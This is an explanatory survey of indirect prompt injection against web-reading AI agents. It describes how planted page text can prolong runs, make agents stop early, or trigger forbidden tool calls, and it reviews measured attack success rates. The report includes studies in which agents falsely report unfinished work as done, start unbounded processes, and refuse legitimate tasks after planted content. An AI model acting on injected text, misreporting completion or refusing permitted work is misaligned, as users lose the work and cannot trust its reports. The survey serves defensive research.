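# Prompt injection through web content and the limits on AI agents: stop conditions and tool use

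## How an agent run is limited and where web content enters it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a system that writes text by predicting what comes next) works through a task by choosing one action at a time. The agent may search the web, open pages, run code or send messages, and the model receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Companies use agents for research, customer support and, most of all, writing software.

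An agent that reads the web can encounter text that strangers wrote in the hope that an agent would treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Such text can make an agent stop before it has finished its work, continue long after it should have stopped, or use tools that the developer wanted it to avoid. Developers set limits to prevent this, and how well a limit holds depends a good deal on whether it is in the text the model reads or in the software around the model.

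### The loop

One task, from the user's request to the end, makes up an agent run. The model itself only produces text. Everything else falls to the runtime, the ordinary software around the model, which passes it text, executes the actions it requests and can refuse them or end the run. A request for an action, such as fetching a page, is a tool call. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets out the cycle in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, and other agents follow much the same pattern:

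1. The runtime assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history so far.
2. The model reads the context and writes a response, which may contain one or more tool calls.
3. The runtime executes each call, or refuses it, and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and responds again. This goes on until a response contains no tool call. Then the run ends and the user gets the text of that response.

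Anthropic's example is a request to fix failing software tests. On the first pass, the model asks for the tests to run and gets three failures. On the second it reads two files, on the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and on the fourth it writes a short report with no tool call. A cap of two passes would have ended the run before the model edited the file.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same design in OpenAI's coding agent. The context keeps growing because each new input to the model begins with the exact text of the previous one, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the context nears the longest input the model can take, the runtime replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens, and those instructions could include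 a limit on the agent.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, put the loop into symbols. Slightly simplified, step $k$ of a run looks like this:

$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_{k-1}), \qquad a_k \in \{\text{stop}\} \cup \{\text{tool calls}\}, \qquad c_k = c_{k-1} \oplus (a_k, y_k)$$

Here $c_{k-1}$ is the context before the step, $\pi$ gives the probability that the model chooses each possible action in that context, $a_k$ is the action it chooses, $y_k$ is the result that comes back, and $\oplus$ means "add to the end". The run ends at the first step where the action is "stop". The model chooses between stopping and calling a tool based on the same context, so text that can influence which tool it calls can, in principle, also influence its decision to stop.

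### Why text on a page can work as an instruction

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows the instruction. The applicant has no access to the recruiter's system and only needs to write something that the system will later read.

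Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the input separately from the command so that the database never interprets it as one. David C argues that language models give developers no way to build such a fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, whether they belong to the developer's rule or the stranger's sentence.

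The input does carry labels. Bolin explains that each message in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending priority) and that tool results come back as a distinct type of item. But the server then turns the whole list into a single prompt, and the model's training determines how much weight a label carries. Some developers train models to rank instructions by their source. David C counts this among attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. His expert judgement is unproven, but it explains why he tells designers to plan for the attack succeeding some of the time.

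Chu (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers. Authority is supposed to run from the developer through the operator (the business that deploys the agent) and the user down to the environment, which includes every web page. But Chu writes that most agents treat content from the environment as highly trustworthy, and that tool results typically enter the context without any explicit mark of how far to trust them. The claim about tool results is a little strong, given the typed items in OpenAI's agent, but the model cannot tell from the type "tool result" whether a stranger wrote the text.

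The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. A Twitter user used it that May, and the programmer Simon Willison, who arrived at it independently, popularized it in September. Those early attacks were direct, meaning that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants the attack in material that the model will retrieve, and demonstrated it against several systems, including GPT-4.

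Indirect prompt injection is worse for agents because their context accumulates, so an agent rereads the planted text at every later step, whereas a chatbot summarising a page reads it once. Wen and colleagues tested how the timing of an injection affects an agent without defences on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the injected instructions. In four-round runs, the rate was 60.53% when the text arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and zero in the fourth.

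These figures are consistent with the idea that repeated reading helps the attacker, but they don't isolate its effect, because tasks in which the planted text appears early may differ in other ways from tasks in which it appears late. In runs of length three, the figures for the first two rounds were close, at 40.26% and 35.00%. Text that arrives with the last result leaves hardly any room for a further action, so the zeros in the final round are probably not very informative.

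Wen and colleagues also offer a formal test, under which an injection has occurred if the actions or results of a run differ from those of a clean run of the same task. Read literally, the test is too broad, because the planted text is itself a difference in the results. The useful part is the comparison of actions. Because "stop" is an action, a page that only makes an agent finish two steps early also counts as an injection.

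### How a run ends

A run's stop condition is the rule or judgement that ends it. In the basic loop, this is the model's own judgement. Anthropic notes that without other limits the loop runs until Claude finishes by itself, which is fine for a well-defined task but can take a long time on an open-ended one. The runtime ends the run when a response contains no tool call, without checking whether the work has been done. Bolin points out that such a response may be a question to the user rather than an answer. A false completion occurs when an agent ends its run as finished although the required work is missing or its findings do not support the answer.

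Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, criticizes the usual signs of completion as easy to produce and weakly grounded. A model can write that it is done or tick off its own checklist, or a second model can judge the answer plausible. None of these shows which observation supports each claim in the answer.

The runtime can also stop the run. In Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, a run can end because it reaches a limit on turns or total tokens, or because it is cancelled from outside. (Anthropic uses "turn" for one pass through the loop, while Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply.) These limits work whatever the pages contain, because the runtime counts steps without interpreting the text. They don't help with an agent that stops too soon, because they only set a maximum length for the run.

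A floor requires an outside check to confirm that the task is complete before the run can end. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets developers attach a Stop hook, which is code that runs when the model tries to finish. The hook can block the model from stopping, in which case the model continues working with the reason for the block as its next instruction. Liu builds a stricter version in which the agent can only propose to stop, and a fixed program decides by comparing the proposed answer with a record of what the tools returned.

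Anthropic's hooks can check a condition with a script or with another Claude model, but a model that reads text influenced by an attacker can be influenced by it too. An outside check also needs a cap on the run, because an agent that can never satisfy the check might never stop. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting the judging model declare a condition impossible to meet, in which case Claude Code lets the run end.

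### Limits on tools, advisory and enforced

A tool-use limit restricts which tools an agent may use, how often, on what, or with whose approval. For example, it might allow only twenty searches, rule out sending email, allow fetches only from certain sites, or make the agent wait for a person's approval before it acts. Course slides from UT Austin summarize permissions as what an agent can touch and when it must ask, and warn that asking leads to "prompt fatigue", in which people tire of the questions and dismiss them.

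Claude Code has rules that limit an agent run and control where web content enters it. Anthropic sorts these rules into deny, ask and allow. The runtime checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule.

Any of these limits can be advisory or enforced. An advisory limit is written in the model's instructions and holds as long as the model follows it. The runtime applies an enforced limit regardless of what the model writes. Anthropic says that permission rules in Claude Code are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what it is allowed to do.

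Advisory limits are easy to add and can express things that are hard to program, such as "use reputable sources". But the loop places them in the same context as untrusted content, meaning anything there that neither the developer nor the user wrote, and the model may follow that content instead. Enforced limits avoid this problem, but they are blunt and cover only what someone connected them to. In the Codex agent that Bolin describes, the sandbox (a restricted area in which commands run) applies to the agent's own command-line tool, while tools from other providers have to supply their own safeguards.

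When the runtime blocks a tool call, the model gets the rejection back as a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. It can still use any route that remains open. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has. He would prioritize safeguards that use no language model and limit what the system can do over efforts to keep malicious text out.

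### What the attacker controls, and an example

The attacker considered from here on controls a page that the agent may read and can write anything on it, but has no control over the developer's instructions, the runtime or the model. Wen and colleagues assume a similar but stronger attacker, who can influence any result a tool returns but not how the tool executes. In Chu's scheme, the attacker considered here is an external adversary, someone with no access to the system who can only place content where the agent might find it. Malicious users, corrupted tools and tampered models are real but separate problems. The attack succeeds only if the model acts on the text and the runtime allows the action.

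Suppose a user asks a research agent what year a bridge opened. The developer has instructed the agent to fetch at most 10 pages, use read-only tools, and stop when three independent sources agree. An attacker owns one of the pages the search returns. All three limits are only advisory if they exist solely in the agent's instructions.

The page limit is the easiest to enforce because the runtime only has to count. Anthropic's web fetch tool has settings for the number of fetches and for the sites the agent may visit, and Anthropic's sample configuration caps fetches at 10. Failed fetches count towards the cap, so the agent may read fewer than 10 pages, and a call beyond the cap returns an error. The cap covers a single turn, so a developer who wants it to hold over a longer exchange with the user would need a separate counter in the runtime.

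A developer can also enforce the read-only rule by withholding every tool that writes, sends or buys. Anthropic explains that when a rule in Claude Code denies a whole tool, the tool is removed from the model's context. But a read-only agent can still leak information, because fetching a page sends a request to a server, and the address in that request can carry information out. Anthropic therefore restricts its fetch tool to addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned, and it warns that some risk remains.

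The stop condition is much harder to enforce. A program can check that the agent fetched three pages and that the same year appears on each. It can't readily check whether the pages are independent, because two of them may have copied from the third, or the attacker may own more than one. Liu's verifier can confirm that an answer follows from the recorded results, but Liu notes that it does not certify external truth. So the developer can enforce part of the condition (three pages, one year) but must leave the rest to the model's judgement, with the attacker's page in its context. If the agent reaches its tenth fetch without finding agreement, the runtime can refuse an eleventh, but it cannot determine when the bridge opened.

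## How retrieved text can change an agent's judgement that it is finished

The agent researching the bridge decides for itself when its sources agree, and by then it has read the attacker's page. That page can keep the agent searching by giving the model the impression that the research is incomplete, or make it stop and answer by giving the impression that the matter is settled. It can do either without mentioning a tool or asking for anything secret.

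Agents make both errors even without an attacker. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a paper on classifying agents' failures, defines a "termination miss" as any further reasoning or tool use after the agent's final answer, and "premature termination" as stopping before the result meets the requirements set in the conversation. Premature termination includes false completion as well as cases where an agent gives up early and admits it. The definition of a termination miss is too narrow for the attacks described below, because an agent that has everything it needs can keep searching without ever writing an answer.

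It is simpler to compare two moments. Let $k^{*}$ be the number of steps after which the context first contains enough support for a correct answer, and $T$ the number after which the agent actually stops:

$$T > k^{*}\ \text{(running on)}, \qquad T < k^{*}\ \text{(stopping too soon)}$$

The model cannot observe $k^{*}$ directly, so it has to judge from its context whether it has reached that point. Because the context includes text that strangers wrote, an attacker can lead the model to judge that it is finished too early or too late, without changing what the task requires.

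### A measurement of running on

In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far planted text can prolong an agent's run, an attack they call termination poisoning. They built one simple agent and ran it with eight different models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that take several steps of browsing, file handling or calculation to answer. The sample kept the benchmark's mix of subjects. They wrote ten texts meant to make work look unfinished, fitted each text to each task, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 3,000 attacked runs per model and 24,000 overall.

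Like the owner of the bridge page, their attacker can write text that the agent will read, but the attacker can't see the agent's instructions or change its software. The attacker also has to prepare the text in advance, without watching the run. But software simulated the tools by generating a plausible result for each call, so no real web page was involved.

The study's main measure is step amplification, the number of steps in an attacked run divided by the number in the same run without the attack. It averaged 2.33 across all models and texts. In the paper's worked examples, runs without an attack take four to six steps, so an average attack would extend a five-step run to about twelve. Token use rose by a somewhat larger factor than steps, as would be expected when each additional step processes a longer context.

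The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Average step amplification over ten texts | Least to most effective text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 3.08 to 4.13 |
| Grok-4 | 3.36 | 2.11 to 4.37 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 2.34 to 4.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 1.82 to 2.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 1.35 to 2.74 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.74 | 1.21 to 2.34 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.73 | 0.89 to 2.80 |
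| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 1.00 to 1.72 |

These figures come from the paper's table of results, which part of its text contradicts. In the passage on overall effectiveness, the most affected model is GPT-4o, at 3.06, and the most resistant is Gemini-3-Pro, at 1.72. In the table, the most affected is GPT-4o-mini and the most resistant is GLM-5. The passage's two figures nearly match the table's figures for the same models, and a later passage agrees with the table, so the error is probably in the first passage's ranking. The average of 2.33 doesn't depend on which ranking is right.

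Xu and colleagues conclude that all the agents were significantly susceptible. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that one of the texts did not slow GLM-5 at all. Kimi-K2-Thinking even finished slightly sooner with three of the texts than without any. This could be noise, or the texts may have pushed the model to answer early. The study measured the length of runs and not whether the answers were correct, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

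For the same reason, step amplification doesn't quite measure how far an agent runs past $k^{*}$, because it compares two stopping points and neither is $k^{*}$. If an undisturbed agent tends to answer too soon, some of the additional steps might be useful checking. In the worked examples, the agent gave the same answer after the long run as after the short one, which suggests the extra steps were wasted, but the authors chose those few examples.

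The resulting loops were milder in the data than the paper's word "unbounded" suggests. Computing a ratio requires the attacked run to end, either because the agent stops or because it reaches a ceiling set by the experimenters. With the fixed texts, the run typically ended after two or three times the usual number of steps. An automated attack tool that Xu and colleagues also built averaged 3.57 times the usual number, with a peak of 25 times.

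Xu and colleagues did not test any defences. They suggest having a separate module verify the agent's progress, and giving less weight to signs of progress that come from retrieved content, but they call these suggestions preliminary. Newer models have superseded most of the eight they tested. They also say they shared the attacks with the developers of the proprietary models before submitting the paper, so those developers have had the chance to train against them. The ranking of models is therefore mostly of historical interest. The finding that models differed by a factor of almost three is more useful, because it means a developer can't infer how one model will behave from tests on another.

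### Why open-ended tasks are more exposed

Xu and colleagues also found that agents resisted better on tasks where they could check the answer objectively, such as mathematics, than on tasks where it was unclear what a complete answer would be. One of the ten texts made technology tasks 3.58 times as long, but mathematics tasks only 1.68 times as long. Overall, agents were most vulnerable on history tasks.

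In the bridge example, suppose the developer tells the agent to stop when it has "enough sources". The agent reads three pages that give the same year, then opens the attacker's page, which implies that careful research on this bridge would go further. Nothing in the context contradicts this, because nobody has said how many sources are enough. The agent might therefore keep reading, as a conscientious human researcher might.

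Now suppose the instruction is to stop once three pages on different sites give the same year. The model can count the pages in its context and find that it has three. The attacker's text now has to persuade the model to disregard a condition it has already met, whereas before it only had to supply a condition that the instruction lacked.

A precise stop condition helps less against stopping too soon. Suppose the agent must find three pages that agree on a year. If two pages repeat the same wrong year, an attacker's page can supply the third, and the agent will meet its condition and stop with the wrong answer. The condition is also still only an advisory limit unless a program counts the pages or checks the answer against recorded evidence.

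Many research tasks can't easily have such a condition. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that compile complete lists from many sources, points out that the agent must decide when a search is complete without any explicit signal. One more search could always find another item, so an attacker's suggestion that the list is incomplete is hard to refute. It is also plausible, because lists often are incomplete.

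The explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. GAIA questions all have short, definite answers, so the study compared questions that are easier or harder to check along the way and included no truly open-ended work. The subjects also differ in many ways besides checkability. Technology tasks include programming and ought to be fairly checkable, yet they produced one of the high figures above. The paper uses science tasks as an example of vulnerable open-ended research, but also describes them as unusually resistant to one text because of their "empirical grounding".

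Some of the reporting is also inconsistent. The main text mentions 14 task categories, but the appendix lists seven. For the text with a gap between subjects of 3.58 to 1.68, the table gives standard deviations over tasks of 0.11 to 0.41, depending on the model. These look too small for a gap that large, unless they actually measure variation between repeats. A better test would give agents the same question with a vague and a precise stop condition and compare the results.

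### When an agent stops too soon

Researchers have fewer measurements of planted text making an agent stop early, so it helps to know how often agents do this on their own. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks whether the agent made the required changes. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs) they told the customer that the job was done.

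Models also differed widely in how often they reported failures as successes, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before acting. It tended to reason that the action must have worked, when checking the database would have shown that it hadn't.

In two of the three task areas, airline and retail, only the agent could change the records, and 45% and 48% of failures, respectively, ended in a false report of success. In the third, telecom, the simulated customer could check the result independently, and the share was 3%. This fits the idea that checkable tasks help prevent agents from misjudging whether they are finished, though the error here is the opposite of the one Xu and colleagues studied. Advani calls the result only an observation, because telecom was the only area of its kind, it had just 15 false reports, and its tasks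 may differ in other ways.

An agent that can check its work may still check the wrong thing. In *DeployBench* (2026), agents had to install and run the software behind research papers. Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent decided to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success. Three of the five models had run a meaningful check before each of their mistaken stops, but they had tested the wrong component, used an easier test than the real one, or missed a requirement of the task.

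Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, come closest to testing what an attacker could add to this. They gave agents security puzzles that required finding a hidden string, called a flag, in a deliberately vulnerable web application. They then added misleading material to the application's pages. Some of it contained no instructions and only, for example, made a false result look confirmed. The puzzle and its solution stayed the same, so they could compare each attacked run with a clean one.

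Some agents submitted wrong flags, but more consistently, agents took longer to finish. Those that still found the flag typically needed about 20 turns on top of the roughly 10 to 30 that a clean success took. On one puzzle with a page containing a false confirmation, Gemma-4 31B still succeeded in all five attempts but needed 39 more turns than the usual 10 or so. On another puzzle, the same kind of page cut DeepSeek-V4 Flash from five successes to two, and the successful attempts took 42 more turns.

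A false sign of success made runs longer, probably because the agents could submit a flag to a checking service and learn whether it was correct. When the service rejected a false flag, the agent had to resume work, possibly still following the false lead. Without the service, the same page might have ended the run. Golinelli and colleagues note that their checker stops a false flag from counting as a success but can't stop the agent from wasting effort on it. They also describe an untested scenario in which a security agent reads a forged log entry marking a problem as fixed and closes its investigation.

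Their results are preliminary. They made five attempts for each combination, reported no significance tests, and did not add harmless text to the pages as a control. Still, the experiment shows that planted evidence can change the length and outcome of a run even when it contains no instructions for the agent.

An agent can also end a run early by refusing. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies planted content that makes agents decline legitimate work, and reports that putting caution first backfired most in models that were otherwise robust. The agent admits that it hasn't done the task, so the run isn't a false completion, but the user still doesn't get the work.

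### Loops that need no attacker

Some of the harm attributed to planted text would happen anyway. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024; published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025) describes endless repetition as one of the most common natural failures of agents and tests attacks meant to make it more frequent. The agents failed in 15.3% of cases without an attack and in 59.4% with injected text meant to cause loops. The attacks worked best when placed in the user's own instructions, and placing them in results returned by tools helped only in some cases. Xu and colleagues later added the focus on how an agent judges its own progress.

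Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 public projects for conditions that allow such loops. They chose projects that use one of eight frameworks for building agents, and left out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. Their program traced every path by which an agent could return to a model or tool call, and checked whether any limit covered it. The program found 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. The researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

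All 68 loops lacked an effective limit on repetition. There were also other, overlapping causes. In 28 cases a tool's result could trigger a retry, in 26 the model's output decided whether the loop continued, and in 23 there was no exit at all. One case was an assistant published by the chip company NVIDIA. When the model returned an empty reply, the program added a corrective message to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up the bill for model use and that 19 could fill the context.

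Forty-seven projects out of 6,549 is about 0.7%, which is probably an underestimate. When Hou and colleagues reviewed alerts from two other detection methods, they found seven cases that their program had missed. They also excluded loops that can't be seen in the code, such as an agent that keeps searching without making progress. But they found code that could loop, and they don't report how often it does. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email, a chat service and files readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending them.

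The loops in the two main studies have different causes. Xu and colleagues studied agents that misjudged for a while whether they were finished, then mostly stopped. The programs Hou and colleagues studied had no limit to stop them when the model's judgement failed. Both problems can occur together in the 26 cases where the model's output alone decides whether to continue. There, planted text that keeps the model from judging the task finished could have the same effect as a series of empty replies. Hou and colleagues allow for this, since their threat model includes outsiders who supply documents or web addresses. A developer who adds the missing limit protects against both, whether or not an attacker is involved.

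### Whether this is a separate threat

Xu and colleagues present termination poisoning as a new threat, distinct from attacks that hijack an agent's actions. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) offers a way to test that distinction. It separates control-flow hijacking, in which planted text makes an agent take actions the user never wanted, from outcome manipulation, in which the task and tools stay the same and the attacker influences only the result. An attack belongs to the first category if untrusted content can expand or redefine the agent's workflow.

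Attacks on the stopping judgement can fall into either category. If a bridge agent makes eight unnecessary searches, an attacker has expanded its workflow, even though it used only permitted tools on the user's own question. If the agent stops early with the wrong year, the attacker has manipulated the outcome. Xu and colleagues define their proposed category by which decision goes wrong, so it overlaps both of the usual ones.

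The best reason to treat this kind of attack separately is that tool rules and input filters are less effective against it. Rules about tools don't help much because the agent is allowed to make each extra search, and a rule against sending email, for example, never applies. Filters also have little to detect. Zhang and colleagues had models check inputs for signs of attack and found that their own attacks were harder to detect than those aimed at openly harmful actions.

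A model decides whether to stop and which tool to call from the same context, so the weakness that lets a web page trigger an unwanted email can also let it keep an agent working. Xu and colleagues write that their attack makes the agent "genuinely believe its task remains incomplete", but counting the agent's steps can't establish that. Many of their injected texts ask for more work, so an agent that continues may simply be following those instructions, as in any other prompt injection.

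Training an agent to ignore instructions from web pages should help if the agent is obeying the page, but there may be no instruction to ignore if the page has changed what the agent takes to be true. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes this distinction by listing "judgment manipulation" as a route to harm that needs no injected instruction. It proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the parts of the untrusted content that are relevant to the task. That is a reasonable ideal, but it would still let the false year on the attacker's page influence the agent, because the year is relevant to when the bridge opened.

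Experiments by Golinelli and colleagues show that evidence that contains no instructions can still mislead agents. The threat seems distinct enough to need its own defences, though it exploits a familiar weakness.

### What simulated tools leave unproved

Xu and colleagues say they simulated the tools because real web pages move, require a login or fail to load, which changes the length of a run. This is a sensible reason, since generating the results let them attribute the additional steps to the planted text. Their study is therefore fairly good evidence that such text can prolong a run, but much weaker evidence of how much it would prolong one in a product that people use.

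The attacked agent always encountered the planted text. A real attacker first has to get a page into the search results for the right question, and then the agent has to open it. Products may also shorten or summarise a page before the main model reads it, which could remove the planted text or leave it in. The figure of 2.33 therefore describes only what happens after exposure and doesn't measure how common exposure is.

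The simulated results may also have affected how long the agents continued. In one worked example, the agent searches for a table of distances and opens several plausible pages, none of which contains it. On the live web, it might have found the table on the second attempt, or failed so many times that it gave up. The clean runs used the same simulation but relied on it less because they made fewer calls.

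Finally, the researchers used their own agent. Commercial products add their own instructions, filters and limits, and a person who can interrupt the agent may be watching. Xu and colleagues repeated some tests with LangChain and LangGraph, two common frameworks for building agents, but kept the same tools, so the repeated tests address only the doubt about the choice of framework.

Golinelli and colleagues fill part of the gap, because their agents fetched real pages from running web applications and still took many more turns. But those applications were small puzzles on a private network, and the researchers warn against applying the size of the effect to production systems. In a deployed product, the result would also depend on limits that neither team set out to test. If the bridge agent normally fetches four pages and the runtime limits it to ten, text on a page can make it fetch at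 most two and a half times as many as usual.

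## How often web content leads agents to break tool-use limits

A cap of ten fetches limits how long a web page can keep the bridge agent reading. It doesn't stop the agent from following instructions on the page to email the user's notes to a stranger, which takes only one call to a different tool. Companies now publish success rates for such attacks. The rates range from zero to about 80%, sometimes for the same model, and much of the variation comes from what the testers counted and how hard they tried.

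### What the agent can do with the request

Suppose the developer of the bridge agent has written "never send email" in its instructions but left an email tool connected. The agent opens the attacker's page and reads the request to send an email. It may ignore the request and continue its task, either without mentioning it or after telling the user that the page contained a suspicious instruction. It may also try to send the email, in which case the runtime may block the call or the email may go out.

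An attack success rate merges some of these outcomes. Ignoring the injection and reporting it both count as safe, although only a report lets someone block the page before the next agent opens it. An attempt that the runtime refuses is harder to classify. A tester who looks for damage will score it as safe, even though the model failed and would have sent the email in a product without that rule, while one who looks at the model's tool calls will score it as a successful attack. Two teams could therefore run the same agent on the same page and publish attack success rates of 0% and 100%.

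In tests by the security company Reco, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got almost the same safety score but behaved very differently. Opus 4.8 typically pointed out the planted instruction, explained what was wrong with it and declined to follow it. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. An empty response is safe in a narrow sense, but it gives the user neither an answer nor a warning. It also doesn't show whether the model or a filter around it was responsible.

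It helps to write the chance of harm as a product:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{reached}) \times P(\text{attempted} \mid \text{reached}) \times P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{attempted})$$

The chance that web content leads an agent to break a tool-use limit is the product of three probabilities: that the agent reads the planted text, that it then makes the unwanted call, and that the runtime executes the call. An advisory limit such as "never send email" can lower only the second, which the attacker's text can raise. The rule therefore fails in the runs where the text persuades the model, and those are the only runs in which it was needed. If the runtime blocks the email tool, the third probability is zero for email, however persuasive the page is.

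Chu attributes every attack on agents' tools in the survey to agents wrongly trusting text from their environment, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion". Making a rule more emphatic doesn't remove that cause, but developers still write more emphatic rules. Anthropic's guide to a model from November 2026, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has a section for developers whose standing instructions include rules about approval.

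### Position in the run, and turn caps

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured the first two factors separately in ReAct ("reason and act") agents, which write out some reasoning before each tool call. Rashidi built 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a financial report, each with a sequence of three tools, and planted a request in the result of one tool. The attack succeeded if the agent then called a tool that acts on the world, such as one that sends email or deletes files, and included the attacker's address, file path or other identifier in the call. The tools were simulated and nothing blocked the calls, so every attempted action counted as completed. The four studies took 460 runs and cost 36 US cents.

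GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave these results in 20 runs at each position:

| Tool result that held the planted text | Runs in which the agent reached it | Runs in which it obeyed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The position of the planted text made a large difference, mostly because the agent could often answer after one tool result and finished before reaching it. None of the tasks needed a fourth or fifth call, so the two zeros at the bottom are nearly uninformative.

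It is less clear whether an agent that reaches the text late is also more likely to resist it. Among the runs that reached the text, the share that obeyed fell from 67% (12 of 18) at the first position to 57% at the second and 29% (2 of 7) at the third. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results give the agent a firmer idea of its task, but labels this a hypothesis and lists other explanations, including that tasks with longer runs may differ in kind. With so few runs, chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between the first and third positions (Fisher's exact test, p-value about 0.18). Wen and colleagues' AgentDojo figures, which also fell the later the text arrived, are better evidence for a real effect because they compared runs of equal length in which the text did arrive.

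A software bug also affected some of the later positions. Rashidi reports that in five combinations of task and position, the planted text never reached the agent, and the results count those runs as ending too early. The bug involved tools that take actions, which come only second or third in the task sequences, so if it had any effect, it made the rates for later positions look too low.

In a separate study, Rashidi varied the cap on turns. When the injected text was in the first tool result, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs under a cap of three turns, 60% under a cap of five and 65% under a cap of seven. When it was in the second or third, the success rate for each position was the same under all three caps. (A summary diagram in the paper gives 10% for the three-turn cap, but the results table and the body text both give 60%.) Rashidi concludes that the cap on turns is not a security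 control in this setting.

That is right for these tasks because the agents usually finished within three steps and a typical successful attack took two, so even the tightest cap rarely took effect. A turn cap helps against the long runs that Xu and colleagues provoked, but it limits useful and harmful calls alike. Rashidi notes that the result may not hold for longer tasks, where a higher cap could expose the agent to text it would otherwise never reach.

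Rashidi also uses the table to advise developers to clean the first tool result, which accounted for 12 of the 18 successful attacks. Cleaning only that result would stop 67% of them with one check per run, but nobody ran the experiment with a filter. The estimate assumes that the filter catches everything and that attackers spread their text evenly over the five positions, as in the experiment. Rashidi acknowledges that an attacker who knew of the filter would not spread it evenly. On tasks that involved reading files, the text worked more often in the second result (three tasks of four) than in the first (two of four). The advice is even less suited to web agents, because their first tool result is usually a list of search hits, and the pages that strangers wrote come afterwards.

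No attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on the same tasks, at any position. With the text in the first result, Haiku called no tool in 9 of the 20 runs and so never saw it. In the other 11, it used a tool but did not obey the text. Rashidi warns that Haiku's rate would "collapse toward" GPT-4o-mini's 60% if developers forced it to use tools every time. The data don't support this. If Haiku obeyed planted text 60% of the time, the chance of it disobeying in all 11 runs would be about 1 in 24,000. But 11 runs are too few to show that Haiku is safe, because a model that obeyed 24% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of disobeying in all of them. Haiku also chose which tasks to use tools on, so those 11 may have been the easier ones.

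Rashidi's "resistance" category also mixes runs where the agent rejected the request, runs where it silently ignored it, and runs where it partly complied without using the attacker's identifier. In one example, Haiku read an instruction to change someone's permissions, didn't change them, and told the user that no action was needed, without mentioning the attack.

### Published rates for recent models

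GPT-4o-mini and Haiku 4.5 were already old when Rashidi tested them. The main sources for newer models are system cards, in which AI companies report the tests they ran before a release. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April. "Computer use" means the agent operates a computer through its screen. The safeguards are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

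| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser, without safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0.00% |

The computer-use figures are for models that reason at length before acting. Without that extra reasoning, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse (20.0%) and Mythos Preview about the same (0.39%).

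In the browser column, the rate without safeguards fell from 80% to less than 1% within a few months, and better training probably explains much of the drop. The safeguards helped the older models a lot, cutting the rate for Opus 4.6 by a factor of about eleven. For Mythos Preview, they stopped the only attack that had succeeded in 148 tests. Zero successes in 148 tests is a good result, but still compatible with a true rate of up to 2%.

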